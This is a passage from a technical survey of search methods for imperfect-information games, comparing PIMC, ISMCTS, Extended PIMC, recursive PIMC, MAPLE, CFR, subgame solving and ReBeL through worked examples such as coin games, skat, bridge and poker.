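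This precaution is sensible, but it can leave the probabilities wrong even when the simulations are perfect. Suppose a search of the five-world game has found Min's equilibrium strategy, so that *a* appears in 3/8 of the iterations for worlds 1 and 2, half of the iterations for world 3, and 5/8 of the iterations for worlds 4 and 5. After Min plays *a*, the correct probabilities are 15%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%, and Max's two moves tie. But because $\lambda$ is 1/2, the program moves only halfway from the original 20% each, to 17.5%, 17.5%, 20%, 22.5% and 22.5%. It therefore estimates that *l* wins 55% of the time after *a*, and that *R* wins 55% of the time after *b*, so it still plays *l* and *R*.

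Whitehouse tested inference and self-determinization in The Resistance, a five-player game where two spies try to sabotage missions. The spies know each other, but the other players have to work out who they are. The table gives the spies' win rate:

| Spies' search | Other players | Spies' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No self-determinization | no inference | 71.7% |
| No self-determinization | inference | 5.3% |
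| Half the iterations self-determinized | inference | 11.9% |
| The same, with a bluffing rule | inference | 37.0% |

Inference had a very large effect, because spies who assume that everyone knows their role have no reason to hide it. Self-determinization alone recovered little of the loss. The bluffing rule considers moves nearly as good as the best one and picks the move the search visited most across all the player's possible roles. The spies in the last two rows also had 40,000 iterations per decision, twice as many as the others.

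With several hundred thousand iterations or more, the version without the special rule overtook the one with it, so bluffing can emerge from the search itself. But a million iterations took about ten seconds and a gigabyte of memory, and The Resistance has very few possible worlds. In Saboteur, a larger game with hidden roles, a player using inference won 54.9% of games, compared with the 50% expected of an equal player. Whitehouse didn't test self-determinization in Saboteur.

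These experiments show only that the extensions reduce non-locality. Whitehouse acknowledges that none of the ISMCTS versions is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. The concluding chapter lists Dou Di Zhu among the games where ISMCTS improved on PIMC, but the overall win rates for the full game contradict this.

The single-observer version removes strategy fusion from the searching player's own choices if all moves are visible, and the multiple-observer version does so even when some are hidden. In both, the simulated opponents can still take advantage of cards they haven't seen, unless the program adds self-determinization.

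### A fair search and one that sees the cards

*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* tested two searches in Gin Rummy, a game in which players draw and discard cards to form sets and sequences. The opponent was an expert program that follows fixed rules. At 120 simulations per move, a fair search that redealt the unseen cards before each simulated game won 26% of games, while a search that could see every card won 85%. At 10 simulations per move, the win rates were 10% and 41%.

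The study attributes the fair version's weakness to strategy fusion but describes that search in two incompatible ways. The methods section describes a determinized search with an information-set tree and cites Cowling and colleagues, which suggests that the sampled worlds share statistics. In that case, the searching player couldn't choose a different later move in each world, so strategy fusion in that player's choices couldn't explain the weakness. The results section instead describes a search that solves each sampled world on its own. That would make the explanation plausible, but the search wouldn't be ISMCTS.

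The small number of simulations may also matter. A player discarding in Gin Rummy usually chooses among about eleven cards, so 120 simulations allow only about eleven per card, each with a different deal. Whitehouse's programs used thousands of iterations per decision. The fair search was still improving at 120 simulations, and the all-seeing search could run all of its simulations on the actual deal.

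The gap between 26% and 85% is only an upper limit on the value of the hidden information, because seeing the cards also removes strategy fusion. Separating the two effects requires a third player that can't see the cards and doesn't suffer from strategy fusion. Whitehouse made this comparison in mini Dou Di Zhu, which is small enough to search completely. An exact search over information sets won about 30 percentage points more often than a form of PIMC that solved every possible world, and about 10 points less often than a search that saw the cards. In that game, then, about three quarters of the apparent benefit of seeing the cards came from removing strategy fusion.

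## What is gained by delaying or replacing the perfect-information evaluation?

ISMCTS shares its totals between worlds for the whole game. Other methods still sample worlds and evaluate each one, but they change when the evaluation happens or which players take part in it.

Suppose a coin is hidden under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails. Max can take a certain 0.7 points, wait a turn and then call heads or tails, or give up 0.1 points to look before calling. A correct call scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 and looking is worth 0.9, but PIMC values waiting at 1 and therefore chooses it.

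### Extended PIMC

Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, delay the evaluation until $d$ moves into the game. Their method, Extended PIMC, works as follows:

1. It samples a world that fits what the player has seen.
2. It plays $d$ random moves in that world and adds them to a small game tree, which records what each player can observe.
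3. It evaluates the resulting position as if everything were visible, and adds the result to the totals at that leaf.
4. When time runs out, it solves the small tree with a method that follows one rule of choice in each information set.

At $d = 1$, this is PIMC. At $d = 2$, the small tree for the coin game includes the call. Max must make the same call in both worlds after waiting, so the search gives waiting its true value of 0.5, and the program chooses to look. But if Max had to wait two turns before calling, a search with $d = 2$ would stop before the call and value waiting at 1 again. αμ also delays the double dummy evaluation, but its limit counts only Max's own moves.

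Delaying the evaluation can also correct an overestimate of what the opponent knows. Arjonilla and colleagues describe a game of rock, paper, scissors in which Min replies without seeing Max's choice, and Max can instead leave with a payoff of −0.6. PIMC evaluates the game as if Min could see and counter every choice, so it assigns playing a value of −1 and selects leaving. With $d = 2$, Min's three positions form one information set. The true value of 0 can then be found by a solver that allows mixed strategies, such as CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation.

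### What extra depth guarantees

Arjonilla and colleagues measure strategy fusion by counting the information sets where a search chooses differently in positions that the player can't tell apart. They prove that increasing the depth $d$ never raises this count, because the search already applies one rule of choice across each information set in the shallower tree, and a deeper tree only adds more sets treated this way. If any strategy fusion remains, some greater depth reduces it, and in a finite game, searching to the end removes it.

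The count doesn't measure how much each error costs, however, so a search can have less strategy fusion and play worse. Suppose move A leads to a guess on the next turn between two equally likely worlds, scoring 1 if right and 0.2 if wrong. Move B delays the guess by another turn, and it then scores 0.9 or 0:

| Depth | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Information sets with strategy fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
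| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | A | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | A | 0 |

A is the better move. PIMC chooses it because it overrates both moves, while a search with $d = 2$ corrects only the value of A.

Greater depth also leaves fewer samples for each sequence of moves. With 10 legal moves on each turn, there are 10 sequences at depth 1, 100 at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 3. Evaluating all of them in every world would soon take too long, so Extended PIMC evaluates one random sequence per sampled world. With 10,000 samples, each sequence gets about 1,000 evaluations at depth 1 but only 10 at depth 3. If the results are wins and losses, the standard error for a sequence can rise from about 1.6 percentage points to 16. The small tree also takes longer to solve as it grows.

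### Where the delay helped

Arjonilla and colleagues tested depths 1 to 3 in five games, playing 500 games per setting against PIMC, which had one second of search time. They expected more strategy fusion in games with private observations, because a player who can't see the opponent's moves has to consider more worlds.

| Game | What players see of the opponent's moves | Effect of greater depth |
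|---|---|---|
| Two-player trick-taking game | every card played | no improvement |
| Battleship, 3×3 | every shot | no improvement |
| Dark Chess, 4×4 | only pieces within reach of their own | 45%, 65% and 80% wins at depths 1, 2 and 3 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | nothing until a move is rejected | large improvement |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 | nothing until a move is rejected | large improvement at depth 3 |

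The Dark Chess figures are for a budget of 100 seconds. With 1,000 seconds, depth 3 won nearly every game of Dark Chess and Dark Hex, but in Dark Hex depth 2 did no better than PIMC. In Dark Chess against ISMCTS, depth 2 did worse than PIMC. Arjonilla and colleagues suggest that the strategy fusion at depth 1 may have happened to help against that opponent.

These results don't isolate strategy fusion, because the programs evaluated positions by finishing the game with random moves. In the coin game, random play calls the coin correctly half the time, so even a depth-1 search would value waiting at 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing three moves carefully instead of one. But extra depth didn't help in the two games where players see each other's moves, as we would expect if the hidden moves were responsible for the improvement.

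Extended PIMC with $d = 3$ also outperformed ISMCTS in all three games with hidden moves. Neither CFR+ nor a simpler minimax-style search over information sets was consistently better than the other at solving the small tree, and CFR+ was too slow for 4×4 Dark Hex.

### Finishing the game without seeing the cards

A program can also replace the all-seeing solver with ordinary players. Furtak developed this method, called imperfect information Monte Carlo, with Michael Buro and presents it in *Symmetries and Search in Trick-Taking Card Games* (2013). As in PIMC, the program samples a world and makes the move it is evaluating. It then plays the game to the end, with each player choosing moves using only the information that player would have, and averages the final scores over the sampled worlds.

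The simulated players can follow fixed rules or use PIMC themselves. If PIMC is level 0, a level 1 program finishes its sampled games with PIMC players, a level 2 program finishes them with level 1 players, and so on. HyperPlay-II, the general game player that lifts its samples to models with incomplete information, uses the same idea.

In the coin game, if the simulated PIMC player waits, it then samples both worlds, finds that the two calls tie, and guesses, so level 1 values waiting at 0.5. If it looks, it then samples only the true world and calls correctly, so level 1 gives looking its full value of 0.9. In Ginsberg's queen-of-spades example, level 1 similarly assigns 1/2 to the line that postpones the guess and 1 to the line that works wherever the queen is.

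With enough samples, level 1 recursion does at least as well as PIMC if the real opponents play like the simulated ones and the sampled worlds have the right probabilities. On its last turn, it chooses the best move. On the turn before, it chooses the move that would do best if PIMC finished the game, and its own last move will be at least as good as PIMC's. The same argument applies to each earlier turn.

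### Why recursion is expensive

Suppose there are $A$ legal moves on each turn and $L$ cards left to play after the current one. PIMC with $N$ worlds solves $N \times A$ positions. If the simulated players sample $M$ worlds for each decision, level 1 has to solve about

$$N \times A \times L \times M \times A$$

positions. With $N = 100$, $A = 5$, $L = 20$ and $M = 10$, the total rises from 500 to 500,000. The real increase in time is smaller, because positions become quicker to solve as the players run out of cards, and players often have fewer legal moves.

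### Exploitability in artificial games

Furtak tested the method on the artificial game trees that Long and colleagues designed to study PIMC. In trees resembling hearts, a best response won the following amounts against each level, adding the scores from both seats:

| Level | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 0 (PIMC) | 0.299 |
| 1 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.055 |

The first level of recursion removes about 70% of PIMC's exploitability, and further levels remove little more. Level 1 won 0.294 against PIMC, 98% of what a best response could win. Level 2 was less exploitable but won only 0.175 against PIMC. Level 1 has an advantage here because it simulates exactly this opponent.

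In games that reveal little hidden information, recursion made play more exploitable. Furtak isn't sure why but suggests that PIMC often rates all moves as equal and chooses among them at random, which makes it hard to predict. Level 1 gives the moves different ratings and always plays the highest-rated one. The simulated players also gave every possible world equal weight, whatever the opponent had done. The disadvantage disappeared once information sets had more than a 30% chance of splitting on each turn. That chance is about 60% in skat and hearts.

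### Results in skat

Kermit, the PIMC-based skat program that Furtak helped to develop, stops improving noticeably beyond 160 sampled worlds. Furtak built a recursive version that uses 160 worlds for its own decision and 10 for each simulated one. Over about 19,000 deals, it scored roughly 7 points more per game (standard deviation about 0.5) as soloist against Kermit than Kermit did against itself. Over a standard list of 36 deals, in which a player is soloist about 12 times, the gain is around 80 points. The recursive version was about eight times slower. Using 1,600 worlds instead of 160 added another 2 points per game, so recursion can still benefit from faster computers when PIMC can't.

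Some of this gain could come from simulating the right opponent. Furtak measured the effect with XSkat, a fast program that follows fixed rules. Recursive XSkat samples 320 worlds and lets XSkat finish each game. The table gives the soloist's average score:

| Soloist | Against XSkat | Against Kermit |
|---|---|---|
| XSkat | 69.0 | 37.2 |
| Kermit | 79.4 | 55.2 |
| Recursive XSkat | 86.1 | 43.2 |

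Recursive XSkat scores almost 7 points more than Kermit when its model of the defenders is correct, but 12 points fewer when the defenders are stronger than modeled.

But Recursive Kermit's gain can't all come from having an accurate model of its opponent. In another comparison with XSkat defending, it scored 83.8, while Kermit scored 80.7 and a player who could see every card scored 80.9. Kermit is a poor model of XSkat, so Furtak attributes this gain to better handling of hidden information. The all-seeing player may have done worse because it assumes that the defenders see everything too, and so has no reason to make their decisions difficult.

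Other evidence suggests that the recursive version confuses defenders. Judged with all cards visible, it lost winning positions more often than Kermit in the first half of the game, but it still won more overall. Defenders also made more such mistakes against it than against Kermit.

Furtak also compared Recursive XSkat with Bernie, an earlier program that runs Monte Carlo tree search over information sets. Both used XSkat to finish their games, and neither made inferences about the hidden cards in this test. As soloist, Recursive XSkat averaged 74.1 against Bernie, while Bernie averaged 61.3 against Recursive XSkat. Bernie was also about 35 times slower, though Furtak notes a better implementation could probably reduce the gap.

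### Results in bridge

Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos (2020), in *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play*, applied the method to bridge without bidding or trumps. Two partnerships played the same 100 deals from both sides of the table, and the score was the difference in tricks. Ordinary PIMC stopped improving at about 100 sampled deals, so the recursive program played against that version:

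| Deals sampled for its own decision | Deals sampled for each simulated decision | Gain over PIMC in tricks | Time per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.19 | under 30 minutes |
| 100 | 30 | 0.52 | about 5 hours |
| 100 | 100 | 0.36 | 12 hours |
| 300 | 100 | 0.58 | – |

The best version did better than PIMC on 49 deals, equalled it on 35 and did worse on 16. Its average gain of 0.58 tricks per deal is about four standard errors from zero. That figure is probably a little too high, because this version was the best of many settings tested on the same 100 deals, but several nearby settings also gained around half a trick. This is a large improvement, since one trick often decides whether a contract succeeds.

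Recursion also worked without a double dummy solver. A program that finished each sampled deal by playing random cards was about 2.7 tricks worse than PIMC. Using that program as the simulated player matched PIMC's result but required a very large number of samples.

In a smaller version with five cards per player, Bouzy and colleagues tried more levels of recursion. Starting from random play, level 1 beat PIMC by up to 0.10 tricks, level 2 by 0.20 and level 3 by 0.16, with a standard error of 0.05. Sampling more than about 30 deals at the top level often made play worse, which they could not explain.

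### Recursion and non-locality

Bouzy and colleagues describe recursion as a first step towards dealing with non-locality. Cazenave and Ventos object that it doesn't solve the problem and isn't exact in the endgame, even though players can often search an ending completely.

The five-world game supports the objection. After Min's move, a recursive program that does no inference gives all five worlds equal weight and replies with *l* or *R*, as PIMC does. Extra levels of recursion can't change that reply because nothing is left to simulate after it, so the program still guarantees only 1/5.

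More recursion can even make the estimate worse. Suppose Max has to value this game before Min moves:

| Search | Value | How the simulated players behave |
|---|---|---|
| PIMC | 1 | Max knows the world and always wins |
| Level 1 | 3/5 | Min expects to lose and moves at random |
| Level 2 | 1/5 | Min expects *l* and *R*, and picks the move that defeats Max |

Max can really guarantee 1/2 by choosing at random, or 2/5 with a pure strategy. Level 2 correctly predicts the result of replying with *l* and *R*, but it doesn't find a better pair of replies.

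Inference can help by making the sampled worlds fit the opponent's earlier moves. According to *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019), this appears to improve sampling programs overall, but it also makes them more exploitable, because an opponent can deliberately make misleading moves.

### Evaluating several worlds in one tree

The best programs for competitive bridge and skat still rely mainly on search, according to *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games*. In board games, however, AlphaZero showed how well search works with a neural network trained by playing against itself. For a given position, the network estimates the game's result, called the position's value, and the probability that each move is the right one.

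AlphaZe\*\* adapts AlphaZero to hidden information with a form of PIMC. It builds a separate tree for each of $k$ sampled worlds and averages their preferences for the current move. This averaging happens after the trees have already used different later moves in worlds that the player can't tell apart.

*MAPLE* presents a method of the same name that averages earlier. It samples $k$ worlds at the start and builds one tree for all of them. In each simulation, it does the following:

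1. It follows a sequence of moves down the tree and plays the same sequence in every sampled world, dropping any world where a move is illegal.
2. At the new position, the network evaluates each remaining world separately.
3. The program averages the values. It also averages the probability of each move over the worlds where that move is legal.
4. It adds the average value to the totals for every position along the path.

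If $W$ is the set of remaining worlds and $v(w)$ is the network's value for world $w$, the tree receives

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} v(w).$$

The search compares moves only after this averaging, so it can't choose a different move in each world.

MAPLE and AlphaZe\*\* need up to $k \times N$ network evaluations for $N$ simulations with $k$ worlds. ISMCTS changes the world on every simulation, so it would have to rerun the network at each position along the path, for a total of $N \times d$ evaluations at an average depth of $d$. With 100 simulations and five worlds, MAPLE needs at most 500 evaluations, while ISMCTS would need 300 at an average depth of 3 and 600 at a depth of 6. MAPLE's number of evaluations is therefore easier to control but not always lower.

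The network's input includes the opponent's hidden pieces in each sampled world, but it learns its values from games in which the players chose their moves without seeing those pieces. In the coin game, such players would guess wrong half the time after waiting, so a well-trained network would value waiting at about 0.5, even though its input includes the coin's state. In this respect, the network resembles a learned version of Furtak's simulated games.

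### MAPLE's results

The tests used Phantom Go on a 9×9 board and Dark Hex on an 11×11 board. Players can't see the opponent's pieces and learn about them mainly when the referee rejects a move. Each program played 1,500 games against the same six opponents, which were earlier versions of the programs in the test. MAPLE normally uses a second network to choose the 5 most plausible worlds from 50 candidates, but the researchers also tested a version that samples at random:

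| Program | Phantom Go wins | Phantom Go Elo | Dark Hex wins | Dark Hex Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe\*\* | 59.0% | 1,063 | 67.9% | 1,130 |
| MAPLE, random worlds | 76.9% | 1,209 | 60.8% | 1,076 |
| MAPLE, selected worlds | 88.5% | 1,354 | 82.2% | 1,266 |

MAPLE finished 291 Elo points above AlphaZe\*\* in Phantom Go and 136 points above it in Dark Hex. On the Elo rating scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

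The shared tree accounts for only part of this. With randomly chosen worlds, MAPLE gained 146 points in Phantom Go but lost 54 in Dark Hex, so its whole advantage in Dark Hex depended on choosing better worlds. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had given AlphaZe\*\* the same selection method.

In a separate test in Phantom Go, MAPLE won 72.2% of games when it used one selected world during play and 83.7% when it used five. Even with one world, and so no averaging, it won more often against these opponents than AlphaZe\*\* did with five. This suggests that much of MAPLE's strength comes from training and world selection.

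The researchers compared MAPLE with ISMCTS only on computing cost, so there is no evidence about which plays better.

### The coin game compared

The methods give these values in the coin game, assuming enough samples, an accurate network and both worlds in MAPLE's sample:

| Method | Wait one turn, then call | Wait two turns, then call | Look, then call |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
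| PIMC | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Extended PIMC, $d = 2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Extended PIMC, $d = 3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Recursive PIMC, level 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MAPLE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Extended PIMC has to search as far as the guess to value it correctly. Recursive PIMC doesn't, because its simulated player eventually has to make the guess without seeing the coin.

MAPLE gives looking a low value because, as the paper describes the tree, worlds separate only when a move is legal in some and illegal in others. Looking and both calls are legal in both worlds, so the worlds stay together and the search makes the same call in each. That call is right half the time, and looking reduces Max's payoff by 0.1. A tree that also branched on what Max sees would give looking a value of 0.9. Not branching on what Max sees matters less in Phantom Go and Dark Hex, where rejected moves provide most of the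 information.

### When the player has something to hide

Now suppose Max has placed the coin and knows which way up it is. Max can take a guaranteed 0.3 or let Min call, scoring 1 if Min is wrong. If Max placed it at random, letting Min call is worth 0.5.

Extended PIMC values it at 0 at any depth, for the same reason as ISMCTS. The coin is the same way up in every sampled world, so Min's best call is always correct. At full depth, the search has no information sets with strategy fusion, but its tree leaves out a world that Min still considers possible. MAPLE has the same problem once its search includes Min's call. Recursive PIMC gets the right answer because its simulated Min samples both worlds and has to guess.

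*Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2023) illustrates this problem with Liar's Dice, a game in which players make claims about hidden dice and can accuse each other of lying. Suppose each player has one two-sided die, and the first player rolls a one. PIMC samples only worlds where that player has a one, so in the search the opponent always recognises the claim "I have a two" as a lie. The program therefore never bluffs, and an opponent who notices this can trust everything it claims.

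Their remedy, like Whitehouse's self-determinization, is to include some worlds where the player's own die is different. If $P_{\text{private}}$ gives the probabilities based on everything the player knows and $P_{\text{public}}$ gives those based only on what everyone knows, the program samples from

$$(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{private}} + \lambda\,P_{\text{public}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first player has a one in 75% of the samples and a two in the rest. PIMC then runs a separate search for each roll and combines the results. A higher $\lambda$ gives away less information but makes the program more likely to choose a move that suits a roll it doesn't have. The researchers found that a mixture could improve play, and that the best $\lambda$ depends on the position. In a trick-taking game, for example, secrecy may matter more at the start than near the end.

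## How do equilibrium search methods avoid both errors?

ISMCTS, Extended PIMC and MAPLE make the player make the same choice in all the worlds it can't tell apart, but they don't calculate how the opponent's strategy changes the odds of those worlds. Equilibrium methods calculate the choices and the odds together.

In these methods, a strategy is a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of choosing action $a$ after observing $s$. As *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this rule depends only on what the player has observed, not on the hidden history. Strategy fusion is therefore impossible inside the search, because the rule cannot differ between world 1 and world 2 when both look the same to the player. The rule can also randomize between actions, unlike the plans that vector minimaxing and αμ look for.

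Linear programming can find an equilibrium strategy in polynomial time if the game is small enough to write down in full. For larger games, most programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) or a method derived from it.

### A coin with a price

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to explain the method and its main difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees it. The owner can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or play, in which case the other player guesses which side is up. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

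The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. Playing with heads then earns the owner $0.50 on average and playing with tails loses $0.50, exactly the same as selling, so the owner averages nothing. Any other guess is worse:

| Probability of guessing heads | Owner's best plan | Owner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| 1/4 | any | $0 |
| 1/2 | sell heads, play tails | $0.25 |
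| 1 | sell heads, play tails | $0.75 |

PIMC gives both worlds equal weight, finds that the two guesses tie, and picks one at random. An owner who knows this earns $0.25 per game.

### One update of counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR plays the game against itself many times. After each round, it asks how much better each action would have done than the current strategy at every information set. This difference is the action's regret. The program adds up the regrets over all rounds and sets the next strategy by regret matching:

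$$\pi(a) = \frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)},$$

where $R^+(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$, or zero if the total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses among them at random.

To compute the regrets, the program weights each world by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. The regrets are called counterfactual because this weight leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach that point.

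Suppose that in the first round of Coin Toss the owner plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails, while the guesser picks heads or tails with equal probability. The heads world has weight $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$, and the tails world has weight $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Guessing heads therefore earns the guesser $3/8 - 1/4 = 1/8$, and guessing tails loses the same amount. The guesser's current strategy earns 0, so the regrets are 1/8 for heads and −1/8 for tails, and the guesser will say heads in the next round.

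The owner updates at the same time. Against a random guess, selling is better with heads and playing is better with tails, so the owner switches to doing exactly that. The table follows the guesser through both rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser's strategy | heads half the time | always heads |
| Weight of heads and tails | 3/8 and 1/4 | 0 and 1/2 |
| Result of guessing heads | 1/8 | −1/2 |
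| Result of guessing tails | −1/8 | 1/2 |
| Result of current strategy | 0 | −1/2 |
| Regret for heads and tails | 1/8 and −1/8 | 0 and 1 |
| Total regret so far | 1/8 and −1/8 | 1/8 and 7/8 |

In round 3, the guesser says heads with probability 1/8 and tails with probability 7/8. The strategy keeps swinging from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches the correct 1/4 for heads and 3/4 for tails.

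CFR deals with non-locality through its changing weights. When the guesser favoured heads, the owner stopped playing when the coin was heads, and this changed the odds at the guesser's next update. GIB's weights on its sampled deals don't adjust to its own strategy in this way.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the guarantee for games with two players and opposite interests. If the players' total regrets after $T$ rounds are $R_1$ and $R_2$, neither player can gain more than

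$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}$$

by abandoning the average strategy. With regret matching, the total regrets grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so this limit shrinks at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving it may take four times as many rounds. In the five-world game, CFR would lead Max to a strategy that guarantees 1/2, which PIMC, vector minimaxing and αμ all miss.

### Why solving part of the game isn't enough

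A CFR program has to cover the whole game, or at least sample from all of it, on every iteration. Researchers used this method to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with about $10^{13}$ decision points, but the no-limit version has about $10^{161}$. Programs for games that large first solve a simplified version to get a rough strategy, called a blueprint. During play, they try to improve the blueprint for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame, which usually contains every position that follows the same public actions.

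Non-locality returns when the program solves the subgame in isolation. Suppose the blueprint for Coin Toss has the owner playing three times in four with heads and half the time with tails, as in the first round above. Once the owner plays, Bayes' rule gives a 60% chance of heads. If the program treats that probability as fixed when it solves the subgame, it always guesses heads. The owner can then sell with heads, play with tails and average $0.75.

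Better beliefs don't solve the problem. In any equilibrium where the owner sometimes plays, the owner plays equally often with heads and tails, so the correct belief is 50%. At 50%, every guess has the same average payoff, so the program can't single out 1/4 by comparing averages.

The missing information is the price of the coin, which lies outside the subgame. If tails sold for $0.50 and selling heads cost $0.50, the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, even though the subgame itself would be the same.

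### Limiting what the opponent can gain

To fix this, the program adds an imaginary choice before the subgame begins. The opponent, here the coin's owner, has seen the coin and can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff. If the guesser says heads too often, an owner with tails will enter and an owner with heads will take the payoff. The guesser therefore has to defend against both kinds of owner.

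In the basic version, called Resolving, the fixed payoff is what the owner could have earned against the blueprint. In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint, the guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits $1. The owner then earns $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. A solution must let the owner earn no more than these amounts, so it can't be more exploitable than the blueprint.

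But the result needn't be much better than the blueprint, which itself meets both limits. Another method, Maxmargin, pushes the owner's value as far below the limits as possible. Reach, which Brown and Sandholm added, also considers what the owner gave up by playing. An owner with heads could have sold for $0.50, so the guesser can let the value of playing with heads rise to $0.50 without making it better than selling. This lets the guesser defend more against tails.

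The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Owner's limit with heads | Owner's limit with tails | Probability of guessing heads | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | – | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| Subgame solved alone | none | none | 1 | $0.75 |
| Resolving | $0 | $0.50 | 1/2 to 3/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | $0 | $0.50 | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/2 | $0.25 |
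| Limits from the equilibrium | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 1/4 | $0 |

Only the last row gives the right answer, and computing it requires the equilibrium values of a game that the program couldn't solve. But a rough solution can estimate these values well even when its strategies are poor. For one small poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified version 0.02% of the original's size. An expert opponent could beat that solution's strategy for the first player by 112 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Yet the solution gave the second player's expected winnings as 35 thousandths, when the true figure was 37.

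Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the result is no worse than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on a larger version of that poker game, with blueprints that sorted the possible situations into either 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Method | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 165.2 | 41.4 |
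| Subgame solved alone | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach with estimated limits | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Solving the subgame alone worked very well with the coarse blueprint but made the finer one almost ten times more exploitable. It also did well in most of the other tests. The danger is that a program can't predict when it will fail. These techniques were a key component of Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em.

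### Why ReBeL values beliefs

A subgame may itself be too large to search to the end. Chess programs stop after a number of moves and estimate the value of each position they have reached, but a single position in a game with hidden information has no value of its own. Consider the position in Coin Toss where the coin shows heads and the owner has just chosen to play:

| Guesser's belief in heads | Best guess | Owner's result with heads | Owner's result with tails | Average |
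|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | heads | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| 50% | either | depends on the guess | depends on the guess | 0 |
| 40% | tails | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The same world is worth −1 or +1 to the owner depending on what the guesser believes, but the average in the last column is always the same for a given belief.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL, a program built around this fact. Its search works with public belief states, each consisting of what everyone has seen and the probability of each thing that each player might privately know.

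In one example, two players are each dealt one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of the game, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone can then update the probabilities for both cards, and neither player has any private information. The two games are strategically equivalent, but the modified one has perfect information. Each of its positions contains 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold, and each move consists of 156, one for each action with each card.

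ReBeL learns by playing against itself:

1. It starts from a public belief state and builds a subgame that looks a few moves ahead.
2. It solves the subgame with CFR. A neural network supplies the values at the edge of the subgame, and these change in every round because the beliefs there change.
3. It adds the result to the network's training data.
4. It moves to one of the belief states at the edge and repeats the process until the game ends.

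During a real game, the program has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it can't compute the true beliefs. ReBeL picks one of its CFR rounds at random and plays as if everyone were following that round's strategies. In Coin Toss, the guesser might always say heads in a single round. That does no harm if the guesser says heads a quarter of the time on average across rounds and the opponent can't tell which round the program picked. Brown and colleagues prove that this method approximates an equilibrium if the network is accurate, without needing the opponent's imaginary way out.

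In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It needed less than two seconds per hand, but training took much more computing power, using up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics processors, to generate games. An earlier program, DeepStack, also used values based on beliefs, but it trained on randomly generated situations and relied on expert poker knowledge to keep them realistic. When Brown and colleagues trained their own network on random beliefs, it learned nothing useful.

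### Two designs in between

Online outcome sampling combines equilibrium search with the tree building of ISMCTS. At each turn, it runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game, but it more often samples lines that pass through the current position. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that this can go wrong because the program starts a different calculation at each position, and the calculations may settle on different equilibria.

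Suppose Min secretly chooses heads or tails, and chance then publicly announces left or right. Max wins by naming Min's choice after left, or the opposite after right. Max can guarantee a one-half chance of winning by always saying heads or always saying tails. But if separate calculations lead Max to say heads after left and tails after right, Max loses every game in which Min chose tails.

In *Iterative Tree Search in General Game Playing with Incomplete Information*, Chitizadeh and Thielscher avoid this by calculating one strategy for the whole game before it starts. Their program uses fictitious play, an older method related to CFR. In each iteration, it finds the best action at every information set against the average of everyone's past play, then adds that action to the average.

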